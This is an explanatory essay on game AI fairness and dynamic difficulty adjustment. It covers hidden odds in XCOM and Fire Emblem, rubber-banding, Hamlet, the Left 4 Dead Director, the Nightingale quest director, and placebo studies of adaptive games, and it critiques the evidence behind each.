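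*Civilization VI* moved back towards leaders with personalities, giving each an agenda, a set of likes and dislikes that the player can work out. PC Gamer's *How Civilization 6 changes war for the better* called this the most enjoyable diplomacy in single-player *Civilization* so far. Johnson writes on Designer Notes that most people hate it when AI nations attack them for getting close to victory, but that a small minority prefer rivals who play like humans. He let *Old World* players choose through an optional Competitive AI mode, in which leaders dislike a player for winning, attack one who expands too quickly and gang up on whoever is ahead near the end. Johnson says that because players have to enable the mode themselves, they do not judge it by their usual prejudices.

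### Chance that looks like cheating

Players can also mistake luck for cheating. In *Puzzle Quest*, the player and the computer take turns lining up three matching pieces on a shared board. Matched pieces disappear, and new ones that neither side could see beforehand fall in from above. Sometimes three new pieces happen to match, which gives whoever is playing a free score. Johnson puts the chance at around 2%, which is consistent with seven equally common kinds of piece, because the second and third pieces each have a one-in-seven chance of matching the first.

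Each drop has only a 2% chance of being lucky, but lucky drops come up often in a long game. The chance of at least one in 100 drops is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). If each side has 100 drops, about one player in ten will see the computer get at least three more lucky drops than they do. The developers repeatedly promised that the game was fair, but many players were convinced that it was cheating. Gomme found that strategy game players also often accuse an AI of cheating when they cannot work out how it did something, and that they are sometimes wrong.

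Showing players the odds does not solve the problem. An action with a displayed 75% chance of success will fail at least once in five tries about 76% of the time. Meier encountered the problem when his team was testing *Civilization Revolution*, which displayed the strength of both sides before a battle. Shacknews' *Sid Meier and Rob Pardo on Probability and Player Psychology* reports that a unit with strength 1.5 had a 25% chance of losing when it attacked a unit with strength 0.5, but testers with the stronger unit expected to win every time. When they had the weaker unit and won against the same odds, they saw nothing wrong.

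Players also responded to the size of the numbers in the odds. At 2 to 1 they accepted that they would sometimes lose, but at 20 to 10, the same ratio, they expected to win. Meier improved players' chances in battles where they had a large advantage. He also made the game take earlier results into account, so that players would not lose too many 2-to-1 battles in a row. With unadjusted odds, a player would lose three in a row about once in 27 attempts. He told his audience that when something random happens to players, "paranoia sets in" and they feel that the computer chose the number to spite them.

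### Hidden help with the odds

*XCOM*, in which the player leads a squad of soldiers against invading aliens, displays the chance that each shot will hit. In *Jake Solomon explains the careful use of randomness in XCOM 2*, the series' lead designer says that players who see 85% think the shot "basically should not miss", rather than that it has a 15% chance of missing. On the lower difficulty settings, the real chance behind a displayed 85% is therefore often closer to 95%. At 95%, the chance of two misses in a row is one in 400, compared with one in 44 at 85%.

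An earlier game in the series also responded to bad luck as it happened. Anand Gupta, one of its designers, told PCGamesN that the Easy and Normal settings had a "bad streak breaker", which grew stronger as the player lost soldiers. On Easy, a player who had missed three times in a row always hit with the fourth shot, even if the game displayed a 1% chance. The harder settings did not have this feature.

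Most games in the tactical war series *Fire Emblem* use a simpler method. Diplograph's *Lie About Probability for Consistency or Vibes* explains that these games draw two random numbers and compare their average with the displayed chance. If each number is between 0 and 100 and the game displays 75%, the attack misses only when the average is above 75, so the two numbers must add up to more than 150. That happens for one-eighth of possible pairs, so the true chance of hitting is about 87.5%. A displayed 90% becomes about 98%. Because averages tend to fall near the middle, low chances become lower, and a displayed 30% is really about 18%.

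*Dispatch*, a comedy game in which the player sends superheroes to emergencies, copied *XCOM*'s approach. According to PC Gamer's *Just like XCOM, superhero comedy Dispatch cheats random percentages of success*, any job with a displayed chance above 76% succeeded automatically. After this helped the player three times, the game used the true odds until such a job failed, then allowed three more automatic successes. It also raised every chance below 15% to 15%. The developers said players found the game fair, "if a bit easy at times". They switched off all this help for the final episode to make it feel harder.

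### Is the player always right?

Johnson ended his 2009 column by arguing that on questions of fairness "the player is always right". He suggested that the makers of *Puzzle Quest* should have cheated in the player's favour by allowing lucky drops only for the human. To keep the contest balanced, they could have given the computer stronger equipment and spells, which the player can see.

He is right that designers cannot argue players out of a bad experience. Telling the truth did not help the *Puzzle Quest* team. A mistaken complaint can also reveal a real fault. Players of *Civilization III* were wrong about the cartel, but Johnson later accepted that free trading of technologies had been a mistake. He wrote that the computer nations had played well and that "the problem was that the rules were bad".

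But players can be wrong about whether a game cheats. Johnson's remedy for *Puzzle Quest* would have skewed the drops to make them seem fair, and the developers could no longer have truthfully promised that both sides had the same luck.

False odds also lead players to make worse decisions. A *Fire Emblem* player might have to choose between a sword that does 10 damage with a displayed 70% chance of hitting and a spear that does 8 damage with a displayed 90% chance. By the displayed odds, the spear is slightly better, averaging 7.2 damage against the sword's 7.0. But the true chances are about 82% and 98%, so the sword averages 8.2 damage and the spear only about 7.8. A player who calculates correctly from the displayed odds will therefore choose the weapon that does less damage on average.

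Hidden help can also give players false expectations. Someone used to shots that are displayed as 85% but hit 95% of the time will miss three times as often on a harder setting where the displayed odds are accurate. They may well conclude that the harder setting is cheating.

Players want different things, so even a designer who treats the player as always right has to decide which players to listen to. In a forum discussion titled *The AI CHEATS! (Admitted to by Sid) lol*, an admirer of Meier objected to his altered odds and preferred teaching players about probability or redesigning the battles so that intuition mattered less. An *XCOM* modification on Nexus Mods shows the actual chance of every shot because the game's own display "occasionally lies".

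Designers can sometimes change how players feel without displaying a false number. Rob Pardo, a designer at Blizzard, gave an example from *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game. To discourage very long sessions, a test version halved the experience points that players earned after they had been playing for a while. Testers hated it. Blizzard then doubled the points needed for each level and gave players 200% experience at the start of a session, falling to 100% later. Players advanced at the same speed as before, but testers now loved the system because the higher starting rate felt like a bonus.

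Openness can also make an advantage more acceptable. Johnson says that racing-game players dislike rubber-banding, in which rivals who fall behind speed up, but accept the stronger items that *Mario Kart* gives to racers at the back, because they can get those items too. Openness would not entirely solve the problem with *XCOM*'s shots, because players who already treat 85% as nearly certain would probably be even angrier about missing if the game displayed the true 95%.

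Designers can also remove chance altogether. Gollop says in *The Gollop Chamber* that his game *Chaos Reborn* received negative reviews for its randomness. He added a mode with no randomness in combat or spell casting, and the bad reviews faded. But long-term players still preferred the original mode, and Gollop was not sure the new one made a more interesting game.

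## Adjusting difficulty and tension while the game is played

The "bad streak breaker" in *XCOM* gave players more help as they lost more soldiers. This is a small example of dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), which changes a game's difficulty during play according to how the player is doing. *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game* (Robb and Zhang, 2022) traces the use of DDA in games back to at least 1981. With DDA, designers don't have to find one level of difficulty that suits everyone, and players don't have to choose between "easy" and "hard" before they know the game.

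### The control loop

A dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) system repeatedly measures something about the player, compares the measurement with a target, and changes the game to bring the two closer together. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) explains how a developer might build each part of such a system.

Most systems measure the player's performance with variables the game can easily track, such as health, deaths or progress. Three to five variables are usually enough. In one study of *Pac-Man*, researchers judged skill partly by how often players hit the maze walls, pressed keys and changed direction. Other systems try to measure the player's emotions from heart rate, sweat, muscle movements or brain activity. Robb and Zhang consider these systems not yet suitable for widespread use because the equipment is often large and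 expensive.

The target is harder to choose. Sepulveda and colleagues think that a designer's guess is the worst option, even if the designer has years of experience. A bot of medium ability could play the game many times to provide typical figures. They prefer to record playtesters, survey them afterwards and use the figures from those who had fun. Even this target is only a proxy, because the program steers new players towards the results of people who enjoyed the game without measuring whether the new players are enjoying it.

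A program can compare the player with the target by dividing the player's performance by the performance expected at that point. If playtesters typically cleared ten rooms in the first five minutes and a new player has cleared seven, the ratio is 0.7. Sepulveda and colleagues give the example of leaving the game unchanged while the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, so here the program would make the game easier. Without a margin like this, the program would keep adjusting the game, because hardly anyone matches a target exactly.

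The program might then change a number, such as the damage enemies do, change a behaviour, such as how predictably a searchlight moves, or trigger an event, such as having the next enemy drop a health potion. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend adapting quickly at first, when the program knows nothing about the player, and then making smaller and less frequent changes. They also suggest hiding the changes from the player by making them out of sight, on loading screens or while the player is dead.

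### Rubber-banding

In a racing game, a player who gets far ahead has nobody left to race. Rubber-banding is a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) that speeds up rivals who are behind the player and slows down those ahead. The program measures the gap between the cars and changes the rivals' speed to bring that gap towards zero.

A simple rule for one rival might be:

rival's speed = 50 + 0.025 × player's lead

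Speeds are in metres per second, and the player's lead is in metres and is negative when the player is behind. A rival 100 metres behind the player drives at 52.5 metres per second, and one 100 metres ahead drives at 47.5.

The table applies this rule to an example lap of about five kilometres, in which the program updates the rival's speed every 20 seconds. The player drives very well for 40 seconds, then matches the rival's normal speed.

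| Time | Player's speed | Rival's speed | Player's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 seconds | 54 | 50 | 80 metres |
| 20–40 seconds | 54 | 52 | 120 metres |
| 40–60 seconds | 50 | 53 | 60 metres |
| 60–80 seconds | 50 | 51.5 | 30 metres |
| 80–100 seconds | 50 | 50.75 | 15 metres |

If the rival had driven at a steady 50 metres per second, the player would have finished the lap 160 metres ahead. Rubber-banding reduces that lead to 15 metres.

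Under this rule, the rival wins back half of any existing lead every 20 seconds, so good driving counts for more later in the race. Driving at 54 instead of 50 metres per second adds 80 metres to the final lead if the player does it in the last 20 seconds, but only 5 metres in the first 20. If the player in the table slows to 48 in the last stretch, the rival wins by 25 metres. A second player who drives at 46 for the first 40 seconds, 50 for the next 40 and then 54 wins by 65 metres, but would have lost by 80 metres to a rival with a steady speed.

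A longer race would not help the better driver much. Someone who always drives at 54 metres per second can never get more than 160 metres ahead, because the rival also drives at 54 when it is that far behind.

Early driving barely affects the result because the gap that the program tries to close is also what decides the race. This helps explain why racing-game players dislike rubber-banding, as Johnson reports, and why a player who works out the rule might coast until the final stretch. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting how much a rival's speed can change. With a limit of 1 metre per second in either direction, the player in the table would finish 80 metres ahead. But the tighter the limit, the more often a good driver races alone.

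### Hamlet: predicting when a player will run out of health

DDA can also help a player survive without directly cancelling out what they have achieved. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes Hamlet, a research system built into the shooter *Half-Life*. Players of such games collect health packs and ammunition and use them in fights. Hunicke and Chapman applied methods from inventory theory, the mathematics of keeping enough goods in stock, to these supplies.

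They wanted to detect when a player was "flailing", or repeatedly coming close to running out of something needed right away. In a shooter, this is often health.

Hamlet records how much damage the player takes in each short interval. From these records it calculates the average damage per interval, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the damage varies. The method assumes that the chance of being hit stays constant and that each hit is independent of the last. In that case, the total damage over the next *t* intervals roughly follows a bell curve with an average of *t*μ and a standard deviation of σ√*t*. If the player has *z* points of health, the chance of running out is:

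P(damage > *z*) = 1 − F(*z*)

Here F(*z*) is the probability of taking *z* points of damage or less.

Suppose a player has 45 points of health and has been losing an average of 3 points a second, with a standard deviation of 4. Over the next 10 seconds, the expected damage is 30 points with a standard deviation of about 12.6, so the chance of dying is about 12%. That chance rises to 50% over 15 seconds and 80% over 20 seconds. A health pack worth 15 points would reduce the chance of dying within 15 seconds from 50% to about 17%.

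Hunicke and Chapman call Hamlet's estimate of danger a crude indicator. It works best for the near future, and they note that other games may need more complicated distributions. Its assumptions also fit some fights badly because damage often comes in bursts, for example when a player leaves cover and several enemies open fire. Bursts make the total damage vary more than the formula allows, so Hamlet could underestimate the danger to a player whose average damage looks safe. It could also overestimate the danger to a player who is about to retreat.

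### When Hamlet intervenes and what it changes

Hunicke and Chapman wanted players to be able to learn by trial and error, so a single dangerous fight was not enough to make Hamlet intervene. They do not specify a probability of dying at which it should. In their main example, a player with 45% health meets four enemies. Hamlet checks whether she is flailing, which here means that she keeps dying before the fight ends, often with most of the enemies still alive.

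If the player needs help, Hamlet may leave a health pack nearby, make her ammunition more powerful, or make the enemies weaker or less accurate. If she continues to need a lot of help, it can also weaken enemies that have not appeared yet, replace them with a type she has beaten more often, or put more health and ammunition on the bodies of those she kills.

Changing an enemy who is already attacking has a quick and fairly predictable effect, but players may find the enemy's behaviour hard to interpret. Changes to enemies who have not yet appeared are less noticeable, but their effect is harder to predict. If they don't work, the system may have to make further changes in the middle of a fight, and the game can become erratic.

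Hunicke and Chapman therefore planned to give every intervention a cost based on where the player was, how often they had died or repeated the fight, and how often Hamlet had already intervened. This was meant to stop Hamlet from giving the same help every time, which could make the game feel trivial or repetitive.

They also described two overall policies. The "Comfort Zone" policy would keep players at around 50% health, with occasional dips to about 25% and rises to about 75%. The "Discomfort Zone" policy, for more experienced players, would make supplies scarce and enemies increasingly accurate, so that players spent most of their time fighting back from 15% or 20% health. The program measures health under both policies, but the second is much more frightening to play.

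### Did the adjustment improve the experience?

Parts of Hamlet were still unfinished in 2004, and Hunicke and Chapman had planned but not yet run a test of it. They would measure the heart rates of a variety of players and consider the work a success if the adjusted game kept players alive longer at the same level of arousal. Heart rate could show that the extra help had not made players too relaxed, but it can rise with frustration as well as excitement.

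Hunicke returned to the system in a 2005 paper, *The Case for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*. According to Sepulveda and colleagues, Hunicke observed that DDA can improve the player's experience without sophisticated AI. Hamlet's bell curve is simple compared with the machine learning that later researchers tried.

Later experiments with other games make the benefit look less certain. Robb and Zhang had 221 people play one of three versions of a simple game. The difficulty responded to the player's performance in one version, stayed constant in another and rose regardless of performance in the third. People performed significantly better in the adaptive version, but the groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or flow. A small benefit is still possible, because if the groups were of similar size, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about half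 a standard deviation.

Robb and Zhang review earlier experiments with similar results. Alexander and colleagues found that casual players preferred DDA, while experienced players preferred a game that steadily got harder. However, only 19 of their 90 participants were casual players, and participants classified themselves as casual or experienced. In a memory game by Nagle and colleagues, players did better with DDA but enjoyed the game more when they controlled the difficulty themselves.

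In *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, Guo, Thawonmas and Ren also describe the results for player experience as mixed, and criticize the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory". A designer who shares that criticism can keep the control loop but give it a different target.

### The AI Director of *Left 4 Dead*

*Left 4 Dead* (2008) is a horror game in which four players, the Survivors, fight through crowds of zombies, the Infected. A system called the AI Director controls when and where the Infected appear. Mike Booth, whose studio Turtle Rock began developing the game, wanted the Director to make tension rise and fall.

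The idea came from *Counter-Strike*, an online team shooter in which quiet periods alternate with sudden, intense combat. In *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, Booth says that constant combat is tiring, long inactivity is boring, and unpredictable changes between the two make people want to play again. His team first tried planning dramatic events for particular places, but "players are smart and they memorise all that stuff", he says in GamesRadar's *The Making Of... Left 4 Dead*.

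### Estimating intensity

The Director keeps a number for each Survivor, which Booth calls "emotional intensity". It goes up when:

- the Infected injure the Survivor, in proportion to the damage
- the Survivor becomes incapacitated and needs a teammate's help
- the Infected pull or push the Survivor off a ledge
- one of the Infected dies nearby, with closer deaths counting for more

Each Survivor's number falls towards zero over time, except while any Infected are actively fighting that Survivor. The Director uses the highest of the four numbers, so a single player in trouble can give the whole team a rest.

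GamesRadar writes that the Director also monitors how accurately players shoot and how well they cooperate, but Booth's slides don't include either in the estimate. The slides also don't include any direct measurement of emotion, so a calm expert fighting with little health could score higher than a terrified beginner who hasn't been hit yet.

### Build-up, peak and relaxation

The Director uses the highest intensity to move through a cycle with four stages.

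| Stage | What the Director does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Build Up | Creates the full range of ordinary threats | Intensity passes the peak threshold |
| Sustain Peak | Keeps creating them | After 3–5 seconds |
| Peak Fade | Switches to minimal threats | Intensity falls out of the peak range |
| Relax | Keeps threats minimal | After 30–45 seconds, or sooner if the team travels far enough |

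Booth's slides do not give the peak threshold or how fast intensity falls, so this example uses invented values for both. Suppose the threshold is 80 and intensity falls by 5 points a second once a Survivor is out of combat. A mob attacks, and after 20 seconds one Survivor's intensity passes 80. The Director keeps up the pressure for 4 more seconds, then stops sending new threats. The Survivors keep fighting the zombies already there and kill the last of them 40 seconds after the attack began, when that Survivor's intensity has reached 100. A rest of, say, 35 seconds begins only when the intensity has fallen back to 80, 4 seconds later.

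Without the Peak Fade stage, the 35 seconds would have started during the fight, leaving the players only 19 seconds of quiet after it ended.

During the rest, the Director sends no mobs or new Special Infected, which are tougher zombies with abilities such as pouncing on a Survivor or dragging one away. Those that have already appeared may still attack. The cycle does not affect bosses. Booth thought removing them would affect the pacing too much, and bosses were meant to interrupt it anyway.

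### A rhythm instead of a win rate

The Director tries to give every team this cycle of peaks and rests, regardless of how often the team has won or whether it survives. A system that aimed for a 50% win rate would help losing teams and hinder winning ones, but it could reach its target with fights that were all equally tense.

It still affects difficulty, because a weak team takes more damage and so tends to reach the peak sooner and get a rest earlier. But a strong team can also get a rest without being hurt, because killing zombies at close range raises intensity too. Under the rubber-banding rule, doing well can only make the rival faster.

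The Director also varies events within this rhythm to make it hard to memorize. On Normal difficulty, mobs of 20 to 30 zombies arrive at random intervals of 90 to 180 seconds, except during rests. About three-quarters of the mobs come from behind the team, since players usually meet other threats in front. For bosses, the game shuffles three options (a hulking Tank, a Witch or nothing) and never uses the same one twice in a row.

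Bungie had discarded randomness in *Halo* because players could not learn from it. *Left 4 Dead* randomizes when and where threats appear but gives players plenty of warning about what they are. The Witch sobs in the distance. The Tank has its own music and heavy footsteps, so players can learn what to do when they hear one even though they cannot know when it will come. Booth says in *Replayable Cooperative Game Design* that announcing an exciting event beforehand makes it more exciting.

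Booth concedes that the intensity estimate is crude, but says that "the resulting pacing works". His evidence is that *Left 4 Dead* sold more than 2.5 million retail copies in six months and won over 40 industry awards. This shows people liked the game, but they may have liked it for its cooperation, monsters or setting. To isolate the Director's effect, Valve could have given some players a version with the same number of zombies and rests but with timing that ignored their estimated intensity.

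### Changing the rules to suit the player

Thue and Bulitko, in *Procedural Game Adaptation*, a 2012 paper, put systems of this kind into a common mathematical form. They describe a game as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one step at a time. It has these parts:

- a state, *s*, which describes the game world and the player at a given moment
- an action, *a*, which the player takes in that state
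- a transition function, *P*, which gives the next state, *P*(*s*, *a*)
- a reward function, *R*, which gives the value to the player of taking an action in a state
- a policy, π, which gives the action that the player will choose in each state

The reward can represent fun, challenge or whatever else the designers want the player to feel. Researchers often use this model for a program that learns to collect rewards. Here, the player collects them, and a separate program called the manager changes the transition function, so the same action can have a different result.

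After each action, the designers allow the manager a set of possible transition functions, β(*s*, *a*). In its simplest form, the manager chooses the one that gives the highest value of:

R̃(*s*′, π̃(*s*′)), where *s*′ = *P*(*s*, *a*)

The marks over *R* and π show that these are estimates. The manager computes which state each option would lead to, estimates what the player would do there and picks the option with the highest estimated reward for the player. It can also look several steps ahead, but its estimates may become less accurate with each step.

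Thue and Bulitko's example is *Annara's Tale*, an interactive version of Little Red Riding Hood. The player meets the wolf and can fight it or talk to it. Later, when the player explores the forest, the manager can have them meet either a traveller who needs help or a group of giant spiders.

The manager estimates the reward from a player model, a list of numbers that it updates after every action. Thue and Bulitko's storytelling system, PaSSAGE, scores players on five styles of play, including Fighter and Storyteller, and each score starts at 1. Fighting the wolf adds 40 to the Fighter score, and talking to it adds 40 to Storyteller. The designers chose these amounts, and they also give each later event a number for each style it suits. PaSSAGE multiplies each number by the player's score for that style and adds up the results.

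Suppose the designers give fighting the spiders a mark of 40 for Fighter and helping the traveller a mark of 40 for Storyteller. For a player who fought the wolf, the spiders score 41 × 40 = 1,640 and the traveller scores 1 × 40 = 40, so the manager chooses the spiders.

The manager has no access to the player's actual reward, so it cannot correct its estimate. A player may have fought the wolf only because talking to it seemed dangerous. The same player may then fight the spiders to stay alive, and the manager could count this as further evidence that the player enjoys fighting.

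### How the framework describes existing systems

Thue and Bulitko point out that ordinary DDA also fits their framework. DDA assumes that the player's reward is highest when the game is neither too hard nor too easy, and it changes the number of enemies or supplies accordingly.

They also describe the *Left 4 Dead* Director in these terms. It chooses between two transition functions, one that adds enemies and one that does not. During Build Up, adding enemies has an estimated reward of +1 while the highest intensity is below the peak threshold. During Relax, adding them has a reward of −1 while the intensity is above a lower threshold.

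Thue and Bulitko derived these rewards from the Director's cycle; the Director never calculates them. The rewards are therefore Booth's judgement about pacing in numerical form, not new evidence that players enjoy that pacing.

The evidence for PaSSAGE is also disputed. Thue and Bulitko say it had previously made a game more enjoyable. But Yu, Guzdial and colleagues, in *Adventures of AI Directors Early in the Development of Nightingale*, describe its effectiveness for players in general as inconclusive.

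### A director that learns what players choose

Yu and colleagues built a director to learn players' preferences from their behaviour, instead of relying on designers to decide what each action revealed. They worked with the studio Inflexion Games on *Nightingale*, then a massively multiplayer online role-playing game.

Players of *Nightingale* earned the experience points they needed to progress by completing quests from a job board. There were 101 quests, and each involved building, crafting, killing or acquiring something. The board showed three quests at a time. The director chose these three, and its reward was the number that the player accepted, from 0 to 3.

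It learned with a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to divide their time between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The director faced a similar choice between types of quest. It gave each option *S* a score:

score = *Q*(*S*) + *c*√(ln *t* / *N*(*S*))

*Q*(*S*) is the estimated reward, *t* is the number of rounds so far, *N*(*S*) is the number of times the director has tried the option, and *c* controls how much it experiments. Rarely tried options get a larger bonus. After each choice, the director moves *Q*(*S*) part of the way towards the reward just received.

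There are 166,650 ways to choose three quests out of 101, far too many to try on one player. Yu and colleagues therefore had the director choose only the quest types, which leaves 20 combinations, such as two killing quests and one building quest. The director also applied what it learned to similar combinations. If a player accepted two killing quests, every other combination with at least two killing quests got a reward too. The game then picked the actual quests at random from the chosen types. Random picking is reasonable only if quests of the same type are about equally good, which Yu and colleagues assumed.

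### The *Nightingale* experiment

Inflexion tested the director during a weekend playtest in 2021 with 252 friends and family members of the developers. The game was supposed to assign each player at random to either the director or a system that chose quests at random, which the studio's designers considered the industry standard.

An error switched 44 players between the two systems, so Yu and colleagues excluded them. These results cover the remaining 208.

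| | Learning director | Random quests |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 75 | 133 |
| Median playing time | 117 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Average playing time | 211 minutes | 263 minutes |
| Average acceptance rate, first version | 12% | 9% |
| Average acceptance rate, second version | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| Exit surveys that could be linked to a system | 6 | 10 |

People with random quests played for significantly longer than those with the director (p = 0.029), although Yu and colleagues had expected the director to give players a better experience. The acceptance rate was slightly higher with the director, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49).

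The paper gives both acceptance rates without explaining why they differ. One may be the share of all quests shown that were accepted, and the other an average of each player's own rate. These would differ if the players who looked at the board most often also accepted a smaller share of the quests they saw. By either measure, the director had only a small advantage in the acceptance rate, which it was designed to increase.

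Yu and colleagues suggest that random quests may have kept people playing because a good one came as an occasional surprise. They also point out that the game was unfinished. Killing and crafting were underdeveloped, and the quests to acquire things were the easiest to complete. In the random group, players accepted 16% of these but only 5% of the killing quests. The director could therefore have been learning which quests gave easy experience points rather than which activities people enjoyed.

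The job board may also have hidden the director's effect. Players could close and reopen it to see a new set of quests, which took only a little time. A player with random quests could keep doing this until a good one appeared. They would then have a low acceptance rate but could end up with the same quests as a player with the director.

The difference in playing time is also weaker evidence against the director than its p-value suggests. Some people played with developers they knew, and may have kept playing to spend time with them. The group sizes are also suspicious, because if the studio meant to divide players equally, a split as uneven as 75 to 133 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The assignment error may have removed more players from one group than the other. People who played for longer had more opportunities to be switched, so excluding switched players could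 have lowered one group's playing time more than the other's.

There were too few surveys to show which system people preferred. Among those who answered the question, five of the nine people with random quests agreed that there was a good variety, compared with one of the five with the director. This difference is what one would expect if the director had narrowed the choice, but it could easily be chance. People in both groups tended to agree that finding a quest they wanted to do was frustrating.

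## What happens when players notice or exploit the adjustment

If DDA makes a game easier for players who do badly, those who know this can play badly on purpose to gain an advantage. Others may feel cheated when they find out about the adjustment, even if they don't want to exploit it. Designers can avoid both reactions by hiding the adjustment, but only if players never discover or suspect it.

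### Doing badly on purpose

In *Homeworld*, a space strategy game, the player commands a fleet and keeps the surviving ships from one mission to the next. According to Game Rant's *Homeworld 3 Devs Discuss How the Game Builds on the Series Legacy*, the enemy fleet's size depended on how many ships the player brought into the mission. Players who had built up a large fleet could therefore face very hard battles late in the game. Some responded by deleting their own ships between missions.

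To see why this could work, suppose the enemy has 1.2 ships for every ship the player brings. A player who arrives with 50 ships faces 60. If she deletes 40 of her ships first, she arrives with 10 and faces only 12. She can then build 20 more during the mission and fight with 30 ships against 12. The developers of *Homeworld 3* described much the same trick: "If you do this mission with no units, and then build them", you win.

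The trick works because the game counts ships at the start of the mission, and the player can replace them afterwards. A designer could block it by counting the largest fleet the player has ever owned, but that would still punish players for building a large fleet, which is much of the game's appeal. Blackbird Interactive dropped the adjustment in *Homeworld 3*, where players instead pick from four difficulty levels or set their own rules, such as making their mothership invulnerable or building ships instantly.

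Role-playing games can create a similar incentive through level scaling, in which enemies grow stronger as the player's character gains levels. Suppose enemies become 10% stronger with each level, but a player spends her points on bargaining and picking locks, so her character becomes only 5% better at fighting per level. After ten levels, enemies would be about 60% stronger relative to her character than at the start, and she would have had easier fights if her character had never gained a level.

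Even an adjustment that compensates for bad luck can reward players for failing on purpose. On *XCOM*'s Easy setting, a player who knew that a hit was guaranteed after three misses could take three hopeless shots before an important one.

The incentive to play badly on purpose is strongest when doing so has little consequence for the player. It nearly disappears when the program measures the same thing the player is trying to achieve, as in an experiment with a hidden clock.

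### A clock that ran fast or slow

In *Adaptation in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns had 42 people play a short shooting game about a boy whose toys have turned into zombies. Players gained points by killing toys and lost points when the toys attacked. The goal was to score at least 300 points in 90 seconds, and players could see the clock and their score throughout.

For 20 of the players, the clock was accurate. For the other 22, the program compared their score with scores from a ten-person pilot study at four points in the game. The clock sped up by a factor of 1.4 if a player was ahead of the pilot scores and slowed down by the same factor if the player was behind. A game that seemed to last 90 seconds could really last from 72 to 108.

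Denisova and Cairns chose to adjust the clock because earlier research had found that players are very poor at tracking time. They wanted to measure the adjustment's effect without players resenting it or reporting an improvement because they expected one. None of the players reported noticing the change.

Players with the adjusted clock averaged 121.1 points on a questionnaire about immersion, or how absorbed they were in the game, compared with 113.5 for those with the accurate clock. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, although with so few players the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5. The two groups did not differ significantly in how challenging they found the game.

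The adjustment also prevented very low scores. The range was −106 to 474 with the accurate clock and 258 to 494 with the adjusted one. But it did not cancel out skill as completely as rubber-banding can. Players who lost time still averaged 420 points, compared with 358 for those who gained time.

A player who knew about the clock would have had little to gain by holding back. To get the most extra time, she would have had to stay behind the pilot scores at all four checks, giving up points that counted towards her final score. A *Homeworld* player, by contrast, could rebuild the deleted ships.

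A strong player might still resent the clock, because someone who scored 420 points in 72 seconds would have scored about 105 more at the same rate if the game had really lasted 90 seconds. Denisova and Cairns warn that players might notice such adjustments after repeated play and feel "short changed". Their participants played only one scored game, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen.

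### An adaptive AI that did not exist

In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns also studied what happens when players believe that a game is adapting to them. They used *Don't Starve*, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and avoids monsters in a randomly generated world.

In the first experiment, 21 students played two 20-minute sessions. The researchers told them that an adaptive AI would fit the world to their performance in one session, but there was no such AI, and the game generated both worlds at random. The students reported more immersion in the session they thought was adaptive, averaging 119.9 points compared with 111.9.

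Comparing two sessions may have encouraged the students to look for differences, or to say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. So in the second experiment, 40 new participants played only one session each, and the researchers told half of them about the supposed AI. That half averaged 124.2 points for immersion and the other half 116.0, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

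In both experiments, telling people about an imaginary AI raised their questionnaire scores by about 8 points. Really adjusting the clock had raised scores on the same questionnaire by 7.5 points. So if players know which version of a game is supposed to adapt, a higher rating for that version is weak evidence that the adaptation works. The games were different and the samples small, so the two effects may not be equal.

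Players took random events as signs of the AI. One thought it "put me into a safer environment", while another noticed "far more dangers than the previous session". In the first experiment, 11 people found the supposedly adaptive session more challenging than the other, and 10 found it less challenging. Denisova and Cairns suggest that people may have become more absorbed because they were trying to work out what the AI was doing.

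The effect on enjoyment is less clear. The paper says that people who heard about the AI in the second experiment enjoyed the game more, but the averages it gives are lower for them (4.25 out of 5) than for the others (4.60). The difference was not statistically significant.

These results count against the idea that players always enjoy a game less when they know it is adapting to them. However, the researchers had described the AI in an appealing way, as matching the game to the player's skills. The players also received no real help, so they had no reason to feel that the game had won for them. A more useful experiment for designers would use a game that really adapts and tell only half of the players. It could also vary when those players are told, because learning about help before a victory may feel very different from learning about it afterwards.

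### Reviews of a game that deceives its players

In a much larger study, *When AI Deceives*, Yang (2026) tried to measure how players react when they notice a deception. Yang analysed 160,835 reviews of the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3* on the online store Steam that followed 54 updates to the game between 2019 and 2025. Yang treated the updates as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare people before and after it or under different conditions.

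Three people read the notes for each update and rated how much deception it contained. A language model classified each review by whether the reviewer seemed aware of being deceived. For each version of the game, Yang calculated the share of reviews that showed this awareness, which ranged from about 2% to 6%. According to the main analysis, an increase from the lowest share to the highest lowered the proportion of positive reviews by 0.37 percentage points, from about 96%.

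Most of this deception had little to do with difficulty. It included characters who betray the player, hidden conditions for quests and plot twists, and outcomes that only looked random. A player who enjoys being betrayed by a character may still hate a game clock that is deliberately inaccurate.

The study also cannot show that noticing a deception made people rate the game lower. Yang took both the ratings and the measure of awareness from the same reviews. Someone who disliked the game for another reason may have been more likely to write that they "felt cheated", which would produce the same pattern.

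A statistical problem makes the main estimate even harder to trust. Yang's model gives each version its own baseline rating to account for anything that affected all its reviewers, such as new content or publicity. But awareness is also a single number for each version, so the baselines absorb every difference in awareness between versions, and the model cannot estimate the effect of awareness separately. Data from players who reviewed several versions do not solve this problem, although Yang argues that they do, because the baseline and the awareness score change together when a player moves to a new version.

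Yang also ran a model that replaced the separate baselines with a steady trend over time. This model estimated a fall of 11.4 percentage points, about 30 times the main estimate, so the size of the supposed effect depends heavily on how the model treats differences between versions.

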